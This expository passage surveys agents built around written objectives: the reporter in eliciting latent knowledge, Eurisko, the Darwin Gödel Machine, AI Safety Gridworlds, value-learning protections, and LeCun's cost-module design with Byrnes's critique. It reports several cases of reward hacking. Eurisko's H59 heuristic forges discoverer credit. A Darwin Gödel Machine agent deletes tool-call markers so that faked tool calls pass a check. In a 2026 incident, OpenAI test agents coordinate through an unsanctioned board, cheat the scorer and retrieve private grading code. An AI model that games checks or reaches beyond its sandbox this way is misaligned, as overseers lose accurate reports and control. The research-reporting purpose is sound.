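Even if an agent's model contains the right concept, the designer still needs a way to read it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, addressed this problem in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in December 2021. The aim is to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions truthfully using what the agent's model already contains.

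If the agent has taped a photograph of a full shelf over the warehouse camera, a person who sees only the camera image will think the shelf is full. A truthful reporter would reveal that the shelf is empty.

The reporter is hard to train because the designers can check its answers only when they know the truth. In those cases, a reporter that translates the agent's knowledge gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the camera. The two differ only when the person is mistaken, and then nobody can supply the right answer for training. Demski argues more generally that feedback on outputs alone can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to predict the feedback.

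Hibbard's scheme assumes a program that can find the thing the designer described in a model the agent has learned. A reliable reporter would provide that program. The utility function could then use the reporter's answer to "how many paperclips are on the shelf?" It would still have to count the bent staple as a paperclip or not, and a reporter can't determine which the designer would want.

The 2021 report left the problem open. Studies from 2026 show that the tools for reading concepts out of networks are still imprecise. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break a network's activity into separate features. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and adjusting one feature often affected several concepts, even in idealised conditions. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict, from one language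 model's internal states, whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the information the classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. A designer may therefore be able to read a quantity from a model that barely uses it. A feature that responds only to paperclips may still be a poor variable to write into a utility function.

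## Agents built or proposed with written objectives

Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, but programmers have been writing objectives into code as scores for decades. Some programs use the score to choose their actions. Others don't use it themselves, and an outer loop uses it to select which versions of the program to keep. In most documented cases, the code that computed the score stayed intact, and the problems came from the data it read or from the system's learned estimate of future scores.

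### Programs that rewrite themselves for a score

Douglas Lenat began planning Eurisko, an early example, in 1976 and developed it at Stanford University. The program looked for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and chip design, and for new heuristics, meaning rules of thumb to guide the search. It stored each concept or heuristic as a record with named slots, one of which held a worth between 0 and 1,000. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program revised these numbers from experience. In a wargame about fleets of spaceships, it lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop them. Eurisko's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after a change of rules.

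Because heuristics were records like any other, one heuristic could examine, alter or delete another. Each concept's record also had a slot for its creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, this slot always held Lenat's name at first, but it increasingly held the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesised, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's group couldn't see why, so they monitored it and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

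H59 forged the record without planning to. Eurisko generated new rules and promoted those whose names appeared beside good ideas, so a rule that forged the record would do well whether or not anything in the program could predict that result. This was input tampering, since H59 changed the record of discoveries but not the method of calculating worth. But the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

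Eurisko's other changes to itself mostly did harm by accident. Lenat had stored its control procedure as records so that the program could improve it, but every attempt produced bugs. In another experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first, which Lenat called lucky.

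The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself with more success. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. They started with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The language model's parameters never change. In each round, an outer loop picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The outer loop then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

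After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues substituted a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With it, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agents' changes included finer editing tools and a routine that attempts a problem several times and picks the best answer.

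The outer loop uses the benchmark score to select agents, much as natural selection selected people, but none of these agents uses the score as a utility function when planning. The agents can't modify the outer loop, so the written objective was secure throughout. A further experiment showed that this security guarantees little.

In very long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and fake results. For example, it might report that all tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The program added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool, and the check counted a faked call if those markers appeared in the model's own text. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding faked calls and up to 2 if it also used real tools every time.

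The highest score without cheating was 1.67. One agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check therefore found nothing, even though the model still faked its tool calls.

The agent cheated even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code, and this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible. Lenat's remedy of protecting the evaluation code would have made no difference, because the agent changed the log that the code read rather than the code itself. It had to be able to change its own logging to improve itself freely. A designer can therefore make a utility function read-only and still lose control of what it measures.

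*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes the test instead. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it takes account of an agent's whole line of descendants. This might catch a rewrite that raises the agent's current score but makes later versions worse. However, if the descendants inherited a forged log, this test would presumably reward the forgery more than one that scored only the agent itself.

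A larger case of tampering occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days on making the scorer accept their cheats. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026), five agents later changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI at first said the agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators thought the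 main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. The incident shows that capable agents may reach a scoring process that their designers meant to keep apart from them. It can't show whether an agent with a written utility function would keep it, because these agents are trained networks without one. A planner whose written objective depends on a scoring process's output could gain by interfering with that process, while one whose objective refers to the warehouse itself would gain nothing.

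### Whisky and tomatoes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small tasks that test learning agents for faults of this kind. Each task has a reward function, which supplies the agent's rewards, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. The results are too old to show what AI can do now, but they still clearly demonstrate two ways an agent can go wrong while its reward function stays fixed.

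In the whisky-and-gold grid, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 for each step. It can also get 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky on the way. The drink raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time from then on. The reward function and the performance function are the same here, so a perfectly informed agent would walk around the flask.

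Leike and colleagues trained the same kind of network with two different update rules. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. Suppose the coin is ten steps away and a drunk agent takes sixty steps to stumble on it. Staying sober earns $50-10=40$. Q-learning calculates the value of drinking as if the agent will still walk straight to the coin afterward, which gives $50+5-10=45$. Sarsa includes the sixty steps in its calculation, which gives $50+5-60=-5$.

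The Q-learning agent therefore made the same mistake as the ignorant agent in the 2016 model, keeping its reward function but losing the ability to act on it. With a rather small change to the training method, updating on three real steps at a time instead of one, the Q-learning agent soon learned to avoid the flask.

Unlike the agents in the theorems, which know how each rewrite would change them, these agents had to learn the effects of drinking by trying it, over a million training steps. That works in a grid that resets after every episode. An agent that could permanently damage itself would need a world model good enough to predict the damage beforehand.

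The tomato grid tests what happens when an agent can change its own observations. The agent waters plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out each step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, it sees every tomato as watered. Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, Rainbow (the Q-learning system from the whisky test) and A2C, and both learned to use the bucket and let the plants dry.

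Leike and colleagues point out that the whisky lowers the agent's reward, so a better learner has a reason to overcome the problem without help. The bucket raises the agent's reward, and the reward function gives it no reason to correct the fault. Making the agent more capable should therefore help in the whisky grid and may make things worse in the bucket grid.

Researchers still use these tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses them with agents built on language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the grids. It describes the whisky to the agent only as an item worth 5 points, so the agent has to discover the danger from experience.

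### Judging a change by present values

Modification-Considering Value Learning protected an agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid by comparing a copy of it that had trained on a suspicious experience with a copy that had not. Other experiments by Opryshko and colleagues show why the details of this comparison matter.

In one grid, the agent steps on arrows to move a box, and its task is to move the box up. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points whenever the box presses it. An ordinary learner kept pushing the box down to collect the points. The protected agent rejected the experiences that led to this behaviour and kept moving the box up. In a variant where collecting the points didn't interfere with the task, it accepted all the experiences, so the method doesn't simply reject every unexpectedly high reward. A cruder rule that rejected all such rewards performed worse, because some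 of them carry information the agent needs.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent just before and just after a single training step, but this didn't reliably prevent the exploit. An agent of this type changes its behaviour only after its learned values have shifted to favour the new behaviour, so it would judge the change by the shifted values. The full method avoids this by training the copies for many steps and scoring both with a frozen version of the original values.

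Punishing rejected experiences also worked less well than discarding them. The punishments made the copies less likely to learn the bad behaviour during later comparisons, so the method had less to detect.

Much of the protection came from the starting values. Without training in a safe copy of the grid, the protected agent did no better than an ordinary learner. About 300 steps of this training were enough for every run to avoid the exploit. Most of the agents hadn't yet mastered the task by then, so a rough idea of the goal was sufficient in this simple case.

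The method also worked on three simulated robots. One was an arm that got a single bonus of 50 from a hidden button after spending 15 consecutive frames in a small region. The other two could get bonuses by making a sensor malfunction. In all three cases, the protected agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, but training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as usual.

In the tomato grid, however, the method succeeded only because the researchers gave the agent a world model that stayed accurate even when the agent was inside the bucket. With that model, the agent could predict that its tomatoes would dry out while it was in there. Hibbard's agent likewise needs a model that tracks the lamp as well as the sensor. The experiment confirms that an agent using its present values can reject a delusion if its model represents what is really happening, but it doesn't show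 how an agent would acquire such a model.

These simulations are small, but they are still the best evidence that current-value scoring can work in a learning agent. However, the agent protects its own early estimate of the reward function. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circles endlessly to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. If the agent had already learned that boosts are valuable, circling would pass the test.

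### Fixed reward, changing values

Many learning agents lack a fixed goal even though their reward function never changes. Two well-known examples are MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, and Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by practising in an imagined world. Both learn a world model and a value function, often called a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. They need the value function because they can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

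An agent that looks $n$ steps ahead and then relies on its critic gives a plan the score

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n\hat V(s_n)$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate of everything after that. The critic usually matters more. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 100. With five steps of look-ahead, the predicted rewards contribute about 5 and the critic about 95. Even with fifty steps, the critic supplies about 60. In chess, where the reward comes only when the game ends, a search that stops in the middle of the game gets its whole score from the critic.

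MuZero uses a formula of this general kind in its search, but with a learned estimate of reward instead of the real reward. Dreamer uses its reward and value estimates to train an actor network, which then picks actions without any search. Both systems would act the same way if someone deleted the original reward function after training, so by that test neither agent consults its written objective.

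Suppose a paperclip factory runs on such a system, with a reward of 1 for each clip. During training, a large stock of wire was always followed by a large output of clips, so the critic has learned to value wire. Then the clip machine becomes unreliable. Running it now would produce 10 clips within the look-ahead, and the critic correctly expects 50 more. Buying wire instead would produce none within the look-ahead, but the critic expects 70 later, although the true figure is 20. If we ignore the discount, the agent expects 60 clips from running the machine and 70 from buying wire, so it buys wire. If it never learns that its estimate is wrong, an observer might reasonably say that it wants wire.

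While training continues, the agent's preference for wire can fairly be described as a factual mistake, with the goal unchanged. On this description, the critic is a set of beliefs about future clips, and the agent is wrong about them in the way the warehouse agent was wrong about its new machine. Each month of lower-than-expected rewards brings the critic's estimates closer to the actual rewards. The description fits less well once training stops, because nothing then corrects the mistake and the preference guides the agent's plans just as a goal would.

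Correction can fail during training too. An agent that underestimates a course of action may never try it, and so never learn otherwise. An agent may also commit to a plan that it overrates and can't reverse. Planning makes the second problem worse, because a search for the highest score tends to find situations where the critic's estimates are too high. Something similar happened to one of the simulated robots in the experiments by Opryshko and colleagues when they froze its reward model and removed the screening test. In one run, its predicted reward rose far above anything it could achieve while its true performance collapsed.

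A longer look-ahead reduces the dependence on the critic. If the world model is exact, Opryshko and colleagues prove that the error in a plan's score is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_V$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step and $\epsilon_V$ the largest error in the critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 and a critic error of 5, the bound is about 4.8 for five steps of look-ahead and 2.5 for a hundred. But real world models aren't exact, and their errors build up with every predicted step. A designer who wants plans to follow the written reward more closely therefore has to rely more heavily on the world model.

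### LeCun's hard-wired cost

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an architecture that keeps the written objective inside the planner. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes its cost module, which computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or the violation of a built-in rule. The other part is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent tries to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

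The cost of a planned sequence of states is the sum

$$\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_i IC_i(s_t)+\sum_j TC_j(s_t)\Big]$$

where each $IC_i$ is a fixed term, such as one for a low battery, and each $TC_j$ is a trained one. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts the states they lead to, and the actor adjusts its proposal to lower the total. Unlike MuZero, this planner would stop working properly if someone deleted the fixed terms, so it is closer to the paperclip agent than any of the learning systems above.

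LeCun requires the intrinsic cost, which is the agent's written objective, to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. This requirement would also stop the designers from correcting a mistake in the cost once the agent is running. The cost functions are permanent, but another module, the configurator, may modulate their influence to produce different behaviour at different times.

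The design also lets the agent act without planning each time. The agent first plans carefully, then trains a separate policy module to produce the same actions directly. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) calls this compiling one mode of operation into another. It saves time, much as people stop thinking about how to drive. But it also produces stored routines like the one that kept feeding wire to a worn-out machine. While the agent runs on the policy module alone, it doesn't use its hard-wired cost to choose actions.

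LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, is now trying to build machines of this general type. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, and that in May 2026 researchers around him found current models of this kind still brittle. Working planners with learned world models do exist, including some that navigated simulated mazes by comparing predicted states with a picture of the goal, but such a picture is a much simpler objective than a set of drives meant to govern a machine for life.

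LeCun is not worried about losing control of such machines. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blamed the 2026 incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes when Forlini interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

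In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts LeCun's general design and asks what code should go into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure in people's company or in their joy, but gives no code for any of them. Byrnes argues that the first three would give a capable machine reasons to seek power. For instance, a machine that dislikes a low battery does better if it never has to depend on people to recharge it.

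The social drives are meant to counter this, so Byrnes imagines how engineers might write one. They could pay people to rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look, train a network on the ratings, and freeze it inside the cost module. A machine with this drive might give a perfect score to a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking it for the drug. Byrnes says this construction is his guess at what LeCun has in mind. But any other version would also have to turn "joy in nearby humans" into something a program can compute, so it would face the same pointers problem.

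He then distinguishes two places where the design depends on learned networks behaving well in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network must give sensible scores to scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must predict the intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the machine has carried out. In both places, the machine's own planning selects for the networks' errors. If the machine can invent new technology, it has an enormous range of plans to choose from, and the critic may have badly misjudged the one that scores best. Byrnes remarks that, to the machine, such a plan would look like a brilliant solution.

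The second difficulty is that a machine's behaviour can depart from its intrinsic cost, even if that cost is immutable and measures exactly what the engineers wanted, because the machine chooses among long plans largely by the critic's forecasts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay added that the actor might also fail to learn to do what the critic rates best.

LeCun could answer that because the critic trains against a fixed cost, its errors shrink with experience. This is an advantage over a machine whose basic objective can drift, and it may be enough for everyday actions, but it helps little with a plan that the machine can carry out only once. Byrnes sees a possible way round both difficulties, which is for people to interpret a trained critic well enough to check directly what it favours. They would then not need a perfect intrinsic cost.

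The most serious difficulty for a permanent objective came up in an exchange beneath the essay. Another reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost reads the internal variables of the perception system and the world model, not raw video. Byrnes replied that he didn't see how this could work, since those variables change as the machine learns while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. His doubt was justified, because a fixed function whose inputs change encoding has the same problem as the belief-based reward that came to favour an empty warehouse after its model switched encodings.

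*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes. One commenter recommended training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text, and slowing the learning of its higher levels until they are practically fixed within each version of the machine. The commenter thought five years might be the shortest period over which these levels should change much, because people would need that long to adjust to a new kind of mind. Slower learning would give the cost module steadier variables to read, but it would also hold back the part of the machine that is supposed to keep learning about the world.
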